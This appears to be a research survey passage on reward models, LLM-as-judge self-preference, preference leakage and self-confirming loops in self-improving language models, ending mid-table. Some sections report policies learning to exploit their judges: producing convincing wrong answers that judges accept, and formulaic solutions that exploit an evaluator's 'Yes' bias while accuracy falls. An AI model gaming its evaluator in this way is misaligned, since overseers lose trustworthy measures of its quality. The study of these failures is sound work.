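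Closeness to the training data seems to matter more. On the legal questions, the Skywork model that leads the table above scored 70.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.9%, and Qwen3-8B, which the Skywork model had easily beaten on general benchmarks, scored about 76%.

Part of the drop comes from the underlying model. The Skywork model in the table is built on Llama, and its sister model built on Qwen3-8B got 78.1% on the legal pairs. Each of the two reward models did better than the corresponding Llama or Qwen model did as a judge, but only by about two to four points. Training on general preferences still helped in Chinese law, just not very much. (A proprietary model scored most of the answers before people checked the pairs, which might favour LLM judges a little.)

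Reward models also struggle with records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), the best judge scored 70.0% overall and a 70B reward model scored 69.2%. But on safety, open reward models scored between 49% and 57%, about the same as guessing, while judges ranged from 41% to 85%.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which evaluates websites by having a model use them, notes that a reward model trained on enough data from the task itself can be both more accurate and cheaper than an off-the-shelf judge. Training data also seem to matter more than model size. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models judge content rather than style, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists 69.5 for NVIDIA's 340B reward model and 74.4 for a 0.6B model from the Skywork-V2 series.

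For ordinary chat prompts, a good 8B reward model is likely to label pairs more accurately than a small policy can label its own. For specialised prompts, a strong outside judge may well be the better choice unless the developer can collect comparisons in that field.

### When accurate labels don't produce a better policy

Benchmark accuracy is only useful here if it leads to better policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then had nine reward models that did well on RewardBench rank the responses. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly selected lower rank became the rejected one. They trained a separate copy of the policy with DPO on each set of labels, then put the copies on Chatbot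 Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and collected 12,190 votes.

| Reward model that supplied the labels | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| None (untrained policy) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

The best labels raised the score by 38 points, so people would prefer the trained policy to the untrained one about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. One of those four was the 340B model that NVIDIA had adopted for its Chat-Hard accuracy. Among the nine models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. NVIDIA was training a far larger model with a different recipe, so its reward model may have worked well there, but these results make Chat-Hard accuracy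 look like a weaker reason for switching.

Malik and colleagues found a similar problem with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF. They trained the same 8B policy with 17 reward models. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of roughly equal quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or when its training prompts were unlike those used in PPO, and some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to help.

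Building the reward model from a different base should make it less likely to share the policy's blind spots, yet in these runs it made training worse. It is unclear how far this applies to the self-improvement loop, which uses the scorer to pick responses rather than to provide rewards for PPO. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, the models' benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87).

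The same caution applies to judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested successive versions of a 4B judge and found that the most accurate was not necessarily the best to train against.

### Four sources of labels for one policy

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares self-judging with an external reward model inside the training loop. The researchers ran three rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B with each of four sources of preference labels. In the first run, the policy graded its own responses one at a time on the five-point scale from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. In the second, an external Skywork reward model from 2024 scored them. The third used the reward implied by DPO, and the fourth used the researchers' method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR).

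The implied reward is $\beta \log \rho(y)$, where $\rho(y)$, the ratio from the DPO loss, is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The policy can therefore score a response without a judging prompt, and the score is high if training has made the response more likely. Suppose the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write response A, and half as likely to write response B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in reward is $0.1 \times \log 8$, or about 0.21, which corresponds to a 55% preference for A. Like a reward model, this method rarely produces ties, but it adds no new information. The reference was the original Mistral-7B, so before the first round of DPO the score could reflect only what supervised fine-tuning had changed.

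The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last column is calculated from the reported average lengths.

| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judge | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 | 24% |
| DPO-implied reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 | 46% |
| External Skywork reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 | 37% |
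| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 | 104% |

Self-judging gained two points in the first round and lost them by the third, while the external reward model produced a gain in every round. But the external model's lead over the implied reward is small, and the implied reward scored slightly higher on the uncorrected win rate (11.43 against 10.68) and on MT-Bench (5.91 against 5.80).

Self-judging appeared to work better with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a stronger starting model, but most of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. Over three rounds, the uncorrected win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% while answers became 85% longer. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% in the first round, then fell to 24.01%. The researchers did not report a run with the external reward model for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the comparison between external labels and self-judging rests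 on Mistral-7B alone.

### Why the two internal scorers disagreed

A policy trained this way contains two scorers, the judge and the implied reward. In the self-judged Mistral-7B run, the two picked different winners between 48% and 53% of the time in every round, about as often as if both had chosen at random.

The researchers suggest that the judge may have improved between rounds and overturned its earlier labels, or may not have improved enough to be reliable. The second explanation fits their other results better, since the Mistral-7B judge was right only about half the time on the RewardBench pairs for which it gave a usable verdict. A scorer that guesses will disagree with any other scorer, even a perfect one, on about half of all pairs. The disagreement is therefore mainly evidence that this judge was very bad, and only weak evidence about the implied reward.

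SCIR tries to make the two scorers agree. The policy writes four responses to each prompt and two of them, picked at random, form an unlabelled pair. At each training step, both scorers then estimate which response is better. The judge compares the two directly, and its estimate is an average over two prompt templates and both orders. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCIR}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{both scorers pick the same winner}] \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

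The first part is an agreement filter, so a pair contributes nothing to DPO if the scorers pick different winners. The second part is a loss that moves the scorers' preferences closer together, but a scorer only influences the other when its own preference is above 0.7. If the judge prefers A with a probability of 0.9 and the implied reward does so with 0.55, the loss moves the implied reward's probability towards 0.9 and doesn't change the judge's. Another term rewards confident predictions, because otherwise the scorers could agree by both predicting 0.5.

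On RewardBench, when both scorers picked the same winner, their choice was correct more often than either scorer was alone. In the third round, the full method raised the win rate from 18.49 to 24.92. When the researchers repeated that round without the agreement filter and its continually updated labels, the win rate reached 22.43. Without the consistency loss, it reached 22.69. Most of the round's gain therefore remained when only one part was removed.

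### What the experiment says about external reward models

SCIR ended nine points ahead of the external reward model. This result suggests that a policy can make better use of its own knowledge than it does through ordinary self-judging, but it doesn't show that external labels are unnecessary.

The researchers used 500 human preference pairs to teach SCIR's judge to compare responses, so it relied on outside labels. The judge also compared responses directly, whereas the ordinary self-judge scored them separately. Zhai and colleagues gained 13.5 points with a different model just by switching from separate scoring to direct comparison. In the last round, SCIR also corrected its scorers for length, but the researchers describe this correction only for the internal scorers. A fairer test would give the external reward model the same help, for example by training only on pairs where it agrees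 with the policy's judge.

The choice of reward model matters too. An 8B Skywork model from the same 2024 series was one of the four that produced no improvement in Frick and colleagues' experiment. On RewardBench 2, that model scores 73.1 and its successor 84.1. An external run with the newer model might do considerably better, although the PPO results are a reason to doubt it.

The base model's small size probably matters most. A self-judge that is right half the time gives the policy almost no useful training signal, so nearly any competent external scorer would beat it. The Llama 2 70B model in Self-Rewarding Language Models agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs before its first round of self-training. For a policy that judges that well, an external reward model would have far fewer labels to correct, and this experiment does not show how much it would still add.

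## How LLM judges favour their own writing

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A judge can have this bias even if it is good at ranking other models' answers. Picking its own answer does not by itself show self-preference, because that answer may be better.

### Separating bias from quality

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's and picks its own 70% of the time. Independent gold labels, such as human ratings or known correct answers, favour the judge's answers 60% of the time. The judge's self-preference is the difference between these figures, 10 percentage points, not the 20 points by which 70% exceeds an even split.

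Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured bias this way, using a majority vote of three unrelated models as the gold labels. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It preferred its own 52.3% of the time, while the gold labels favoured them 54.5% of the time. The gold labels are approximate, since they matched human choices on 74 of 100 pairs.

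The excess also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is $\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the quality gap and $b$ is the bonus the judge gives its own answer. If every pair in the 70% example has the same quality gap, $\delta$ is 0.41 and $b$ is 0.44. With the same bonus, a judge whose answers should win 95% of the time would pick them 96.7% of the time, an excess of 1.7 points. A judge that writes much better answers than its competitor can therefore look almost unbiased.

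### How much of the bias is guessing

Chen and colleagues found more bias in small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had an excess of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version. But a 0.5B model usually writes the worse answer, and a judge that cannot distinguish better answers from worse ones will pick that answer about half the time even without bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated guessing from bias. On questions where the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a competitor's, they measured how often the judge still favoured it. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the competitor, and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. The middle column below is calculated from the other two.

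| Judge and task | Favours its own worse answer | Favours another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

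Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The small Qwen model was just guessing. The two 70B-class models had a real bias, although those results come from only 50 and 58 questions. Some of the replacement answers may have come from the judge's own model family, in which case the control would hide any bias towards the whole family.

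### Measurements on newer models

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested how 20 models judged answers of roughly equal quality. For 100 prompts, they paired answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose any given one 43% of the time, so its self-preference was 31 percentage points, the highest of the 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −23 points, because it chose its own answer 19% of the time and any given answer from another model 42% of the time. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were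 close to zero.

"Equal quality" here means equal according to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's negative score might partly reflect disagreement with those two models about how good its answers are. Even so, scores vary enough between judges that a developer should measure the bias of the particular judge instead of assuming a typical one.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen each one. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average ratings. But the advantage fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each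 judge, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

The researchers then told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The judges rated a set 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, regardless of who had chosen it. Labels also changed the ratings of full research proposals, so the effect is not limited to this unusual task.

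### Whether reasoning models are less biased

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that reasoning at length before the verdict makes judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated this test with their control for guessing, reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but tended to increase it in Qwen models.

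Chen and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32B Qwen base. The excess was 2.6 points for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 4.8 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.6 for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. QwQ had little room to show a bias because the gold labels already favoured its answers 92.4% of the time. Converted into the bonus $b$, the figures are about 0.11, 0.19 and 0.09, so QwQ and the ordinary model are nearly equal. All three differences are small for a test with 500 prompts.

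In Yang and colleagues' test, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a self-preference of 12.4 points and the ordinary version 9.0. Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, had negative scores, but in a separate check they picked the clearly better of two answers only 55% and 51% of the time, so their self-preference scores mean little.

### Familiar text

One proposed cause is that judges favour text that is easy for them to predict. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on conversations for which people had already voted for the better response. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and in most cases it made little difference whether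 the judge had written the response.

GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in that study. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. The researchers could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so the evidence for the familiarity explanation comes from other models.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar pattern within model families. They used larger and smaller versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge rated its own responses, but a response still received 6.7 points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Same-family text was also about twice as predictable per token. Once the researchers accounted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. This is a correlation,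 and good writing may also be easier to predict. A direct test would change how predictable a response is without changing its quality.

### Recognised style and shared opinions

A judge might also recognise its own style or favour answers that agree with its opinion. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to separate these causes by disguising who wrote each answer.

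Researchers gave models long passages with multiple-choice questions, and each model wrote a choice and a short justification. Because the correct choices were known, they could identify harmful self-preference, in which a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73% of comparisons, although it actually won 66%. Across the judges, models tended to favour the answers they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63 in the harmful cases. This correlation alone does not show that recognition causes the bias, since a model may guess that it wrote whichever answer it agrees with.

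The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges became worse at recognising their own answers and better at rejecting them when they were wrong. In those cases, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy rose from 27% to 34%, for example, and Kimi-K2's from 29% to 32%. The edits affected judges much less when they compared two other models' answers, and human raters found no difference in quality, so worse answers do not explain the change.

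A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in its own style, recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. The answers still made different claims, and the judge favoured the claim it agreed with. Another test swapped the justifications, so that the judge's choice came with the competitor's reasoning and the competitor's choice came with the judge's. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the correct answer when it came with reasoning they had written, so style also influenced them.

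Rewriting both answers can help when the task is more open-ended. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' responses to general instructions in a livelier style, and the excess for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Such tasks often have no single correct claim for the judge to agree or disagree with. But the two experiments used different rewriters, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

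The cause of self-preference matters for self-improvement because a self-judge usually compares two responses from the same policy. It wrote both, so recognising its own writing gives it no reason to prefer either, but it may still favour the one that is more predictable or closer to what it has already learned. For example, if a policy has wrongly learned that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, three of its four responses might repeat the error and one might get it right. The judge will probably mark down the correct response. The next section covers what happens when such verdicts become training labels.

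### Reducing the bias

The easiest precaution is to leave authorship out of the judge's prompt, given how much labels alone changed the ratings in Chae and colleagues' experiment. Warning the judge about the bias seems to do little. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reminded Llama-3.1-8B of its self-preference when it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, but this corrected none of its unjustified choices.

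Asking narrower questions worked better. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took a majority vote. Average self-preference fell by 31.5%, and LongCat's fell by 69.9%. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. This may not help much with shared opinions, because a judge with a false belief will also get the accuracy question wrong.

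Calibration adjusts a judge's scores without changing the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it on GPT-4's bias towards models trained on GPT outputs. The judge's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred another model's response than when they preferred the related model's. Correcting the scores with a held-out set of comparisons reduced this gap to 7.3 points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6, and with a warning in the prompt it was 18.3.

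Activation steering adds a vector to the judge's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) while it judges. Barzdukas and colleagues derived such vectors by comparing activations in biased and unbiased judgments. Their three most effective vectors each reversed 97% of the model's unjustified preferences for its own summaries, but also reversed between 47% and 93% of the justified ones. Fine-tuning the judge with DPO reversed only 49% of the unjustified preferences, but just 11% of the justified ones. DPO looks better for labelling preference pairs, since steering introduces many new wrong labels while correcting others.

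### When the judge comes from a related model

With an outside judge, the policy no longer judges its own outputs, but the two models may still be related. Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. They then had judges compare these two students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average under both judges. If each student won 61.8% of comparisons under its related judge and 38.2% under the other, the score would be 23.6%.

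| Who wrote the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same developer | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' responses, with accuracies between 30% and 53%, so leakage does not seem to require recognition. Part of the leakage comes from style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, leakage in a similar test fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage also varies by pair of judges, and was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

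These scores mostly come from students that imitated another model's answers, whereas a judge in self-improvement only ranks the policy's own answers. When Li and colleagues used the two models to label preference pairs and trained with DPO, leakage fell to 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of 52.6% and 47.4% in the example above. The effect is modest, but it comes from one pair of judges and one round of training. A judge from the policy's own family may also share its preferences about text, as Awuni and colleagues' results suggest. A judge from another family is therefore a sensible default if it is equally accurate.

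### When a judge also scores the benchmark

Many of the gains reported for self-improvement are measured on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which use GPT-4 as the judge. If GPT-4 or a closely related model also labelled the training pairs, part of the policy's higher win rate may come from learning the judge's preferences rather than from writing better responses.

The possible distortion is large compared with the differences between leading models. Awuni and colleagues report that their 6.7-point family effect exceeds eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten, where the median gap is 1.09 points. The effect and the gaps are different quantities, so this comparison does not show that the ranking is wrong. On real leaderboards, Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on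 AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena, where people vote. The difference is in the expected direction, but three models are very little evidence.

An unrelated benchmark judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. LLM judges share some preferences, so a policy trained on one judge's labels can learn habits that a different judge also rewards. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Averaging several judges' scores does not cancel a bias that they all have.

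This affects the previous section's comparison of four label sources, which used AlpacaEval 2.0 as the benchmark. If the benchmark favours policies trained on judges' labels, it inflates the scores of SCIR and ordinary self-judging more than the score of the run with the external reward model. Correcting for this would shrink SCIR's nine-point lead over the external model and widen the external model's five-point lead over self-judging, by an unknown amount. Human votes, such as those Frick and colleagues collected, avoid the problem, as do questions whose answers a program can check.

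## How a self-judging model reinforces its own mistakes

A self-judging model relies on the same false beliefs when it judges answers as when it writes them, so some of its labels reward wrong answers. Training on those labels makes the same mistakes more likely, and it changes the judge as well as the policy because the two are one model. This feedback loop is called self-confirmation.

### One mistake over several rounds

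Take the earlier example of the policy that has wrongly learned that a medicine is safe in pregnancy. Three of its four responses call the medicine safe, and the self-judge gives its lowest grade to the one that warns against it. The loop then continues:

1. A "safe" response becomes the chosen one and the warning becomes the rejected one.
2. DPO makes the error more likely and the warning less likely.
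3. The updated model judges the next round. Since the same weights write and grade the responses, it will probably mark down a warning even more heavily.

The judge also gets fewer chances to correct the error. If a quarter of the policy's responses contain the warning, 68% of sets of four responses include at least one that does. If training cuts that share to 5%, only 19% do. In the remaining sets, every response makes the error, so even a perfect judge could not pick a correct one.

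The same loop can also reinforce correct answers, so whether a self-judging model improves depends a lot on how often its confident answers are right.

### Measuring the loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies self-confirmation in reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Most of its rewards come from agreement among the policy's own answers, not from a prompted judge. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every response with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. A frequency reward scores each response by the share of responses that reached the same answer.

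They propose three measures of what goes wrong. For a group of $G$ responses, let $r_i$ be the reward that training uses, $r_i^*$ the true reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the policy's own answers alone would give. Reward noise is the average size of the error, and policy–reward coupling is how closely the reward follows the policy's own answers:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \text{coupling} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

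Skew measures whether the errors tend towards over-reward, which is excess reward for wrong answers, or under-reward, which is missing reward for right ones. It is the ratio of under-reward to over-reward, minus the ratio that random errors would produce, which is $p/(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of the answers is right. A negative skew means the errors tend towards over-reward.

Suppose 70% of the policy's responses give one wrong answer, 20% give the right answer and 10% give another wrong answer.

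| Answer | Share of responses | True reward | Majority-vote reward | Frequency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 70% | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Right answer | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rare wrong answer | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The majority vote has a noise of 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.9. The frequency reward has a noise of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66. Both have a coupling of 1, because the rewards come entirely from the policy's own answers.

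The frequency reward has less noise here, but it still favors the wrong answer. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in these experiments, compares each reward with the group average, which is 0.7 for the majority vote and 0.54 for the frequency reward. Under both schemes, the common wrong answer scores above average and the right answer scores below it. When the majority is right, the frequency reward is noisier than the majority vote. If the 70% answer were correct, the frequency reward would have noise of 0.26 and the majority vote would have none.

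Skew is harder to see in a single question. The majority vote's ratio of under-reward to over-reward is 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29, which is close to the 0.25 that random errors would give, because most of the answers are wrong. Suppose we add a second question on which 70% of the answers are right and the majority vote makes no errors. Across both questions, 45% of the answers are right, so random errors would give a ratio of 0.82. The actual ratio is still 0.29, so the skew is 0.29 − 0.82 = −0.53. The vote makes errors only on questions where most of the policy's answers are the same wrong answer, and most of those errors are over-rewards.

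### Why over-reward does more harm

To separate the effects of the three measures, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems, adding chosen kinds of error to the true rewards. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually made training collapse. Stronger coupling helped when the policy's most common answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. At the same noise level, over-reward did more harm than under-reward.

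Their explanation is that under-reward weakens the push towards right answers, while over-reward pushes the policy towards wrong ones. A policy that misses some of its rewards can still learn from other correct responses, but one that is rewarded for an error will produce it more often, which under a majority vote makes the error more likely to be rewarded again.

Another experiment corrected some of the reward errors in a run that used majority-vote rewards. Without corrections, the model reached 57.6% accuracy. Correcting 30% of the over-rewards raised this to 75.4%, correcting half raised it to 83.1%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. Correcting every under-reward gave only 74.8%.

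This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because over-rewards were probably more numerous. In the 70/20/10 example, correcting 30% of the over-reward removes about as much error as correcting all of the under-reward (0.21 against 0.20), and in the experiment those two corrections gave almost the same accuracy. The test with constant noise is better evidence that over-reward is worse than the same amount of under-reward.

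When a judge prefers a wrong answer to a right one, DPO trains the model toward the wrong answer and away from the right one in the same update.

### Pooling answers from several policies

The researchers propose reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), which trains several copies of the policy on different prompts and pools their answers to calculate the reward. Suppose a second copy gives the right answer 80% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time. Averaged over the two copies, the right answer gets 50% of the vote and the common wrong answer 40%. Majority voting therefore picks the right answer, and the reward noise on the first copy's responses falls from 0.9 to zero, while coupling falls from 1 to 0.1. Pooling would not help if both copies favoured the same wrong answer.

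RLER also blends majority-vote and frequency rewards, relying more on the majority when the ensemble is confident. It trains on fewer majority answers when the ensemble is not confident. At the end, it merges the copies into one model. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of math problems, using two copies for RLER.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts right |
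|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Self-judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Frequency | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding (best earlier self-rewarding method tested) | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Verified answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER's accuracy is 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) above the best self-rewarding baseline and 1.4 points (3.6%) below training on verified answers. Most of the benefit comes from pooling answers across the ensemble. On the arithmetic problems, majority voting within one policy reached 57.4%, majority voting across the ensemble 67.6% and the full method 71.5%.

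Training the model on its own majority vote made its typical attempt more accurate, but it solved fewer problems when given eight attempts at each, as the last column of the table shows. Correct answers that had been in the minority became rarer or disappeared. RLER reduced this variety less, and training on verified answers did not reduce it.

The self-judge left this model worse than it was before training. Self-judging improved accuracy in three of the paper's four other comparisons, including a rise from 48.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general knowledge. However, a majority vote beat self-judging in all five. A judge's rewards depend less directly than a majority vote's on how often the policy gives an answer. Coupling was lower overall with the judge, but it could remain high on wrong answers, where it does the most harm.

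### The loop with a prompted judge

Agreement among answers only works as a reward when the answers are short enough to match. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested a loop closer to Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which the model is prompted to judge its own answers. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions, judged the answers without seeing the solutions, and then trained with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou kept the policy from reasoning at length so that it would make many mistakes.

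After training, the judge accepted 94% of the policy's answers to the test questions, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou repeated the training with labels based on the correct answers, accuracy improved by three points and the judge's acceptance rate did not rise relative to it. The inflated acceptance rate was therefore caused by the judge's labels, not DPO.

When a policy is wrong 80% of the time, many pairs must consist of two wrong answers. The label then indicates only which mistake the judge found more convincing, and DPO trains the policy to make more mistakes of that kind. Zhou also had the original judge, frozen before training, grade a sample of wrong answers. It accepted 65% of those from the starting policy and 89% of those from the trained one. The policy had learned to write errors that even the unchanged judge accepted, and other models accepted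 many of them too.

How far the acceptance rate can exceed true accuracy depends on how many mistakes the policy makes. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, the gap is

$$\text{acceptance rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-\text{accuracy})\,a - \text{accuracy}\cdot b$$

The gap cannot be larger than the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the policy reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only nine points. Even a weaker policy does not always show the inflation, since two of five runs with Gemma-3-12B had none.

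A self-judging model can also start reinforcing its mistakes late in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model rewarded itself by answering questions about its own solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, so the reward alone would not have revealed the failure. The solutions had become formulaic and exploited the evaluator's tendency to answer "Yes".

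### How accurate the judge has to be

Zhu and colleagues looked for the point at which a self-judge becomes too inaccurate to train on. They define self-reward fidelity as the judge's agreement with a trusted evaluator on answers from the current policy:

$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\big]$$

Here $r$ is the self-judge's reward and $o$ is the trusted evaluator's, both between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of cases where the two agree. GPT-5 was the trusted evaluator, so "quality" in these experiments means GPT-5's approval, not a human rating.

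In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered safety-related prompts and judged whether its own answers were safe. Three rounds of ordinary self-judging raised its fidelity from 84.8% to 91.1% and its answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%.

The researchers then lowered the initial fidelity by flipping some of the judge's correct labels. At 80.6% fidelity, quality after three rounds was 0.3 points higher than at the start. At 76.3% it was 6.1 points lower, and at 72.1% it was 13.3 points lower. Flipping 15% of the correct labels was enough to turn a small improvement into a clear decline. At 17.0% fidelity, where most labels were reversed, quality fell to 11.6%.

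The smaller Llama-3.2-3B collapsed without any added errors. Over three rounds, its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% and its fidelity fell from 71.8% to 44.4%, leaving the two almost equal. A judge that approved every answer would make them equal, because it would be right only when the answer was good. The figures are therefore consistent with a judge that had nearly stopped rejecting answers, though other patterns of error could also produce them.

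A fidelity of 80% is not a general safety threshold. When 89.9% of the answers are good, a judge that approves everything has a fidelity of 89.9%, higher than the real judge's 84.8%, yet it produces only ties and therefore no preference pairs. Fidelity is more useful for tracking one model on one task. Estimating it also takes fairly few labelled answers. With 128, the estimates had a standard deviation of about one to two points.

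### What happens when the judge is frozen

Bad labels would harm the policy no matter who produced them, so a decline alone does not prove self-confirmation. Zhu and colleagues separated the two effects by running each experiment twice. Both runs started with the same model, prompts, responses and corrupted labels, so the first update was the same. In later rounds, the researchers added no more errors, and both policies continued to train on fresh responses. One run used the current model as the judge, and the other used a frozen copy of the original model.

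The table gives changes in answer quality in percentage points. The second column is calculated from the reported totals.

| Initial fidelity | First update (shared) | Next two rounds, judge changes with the policy | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
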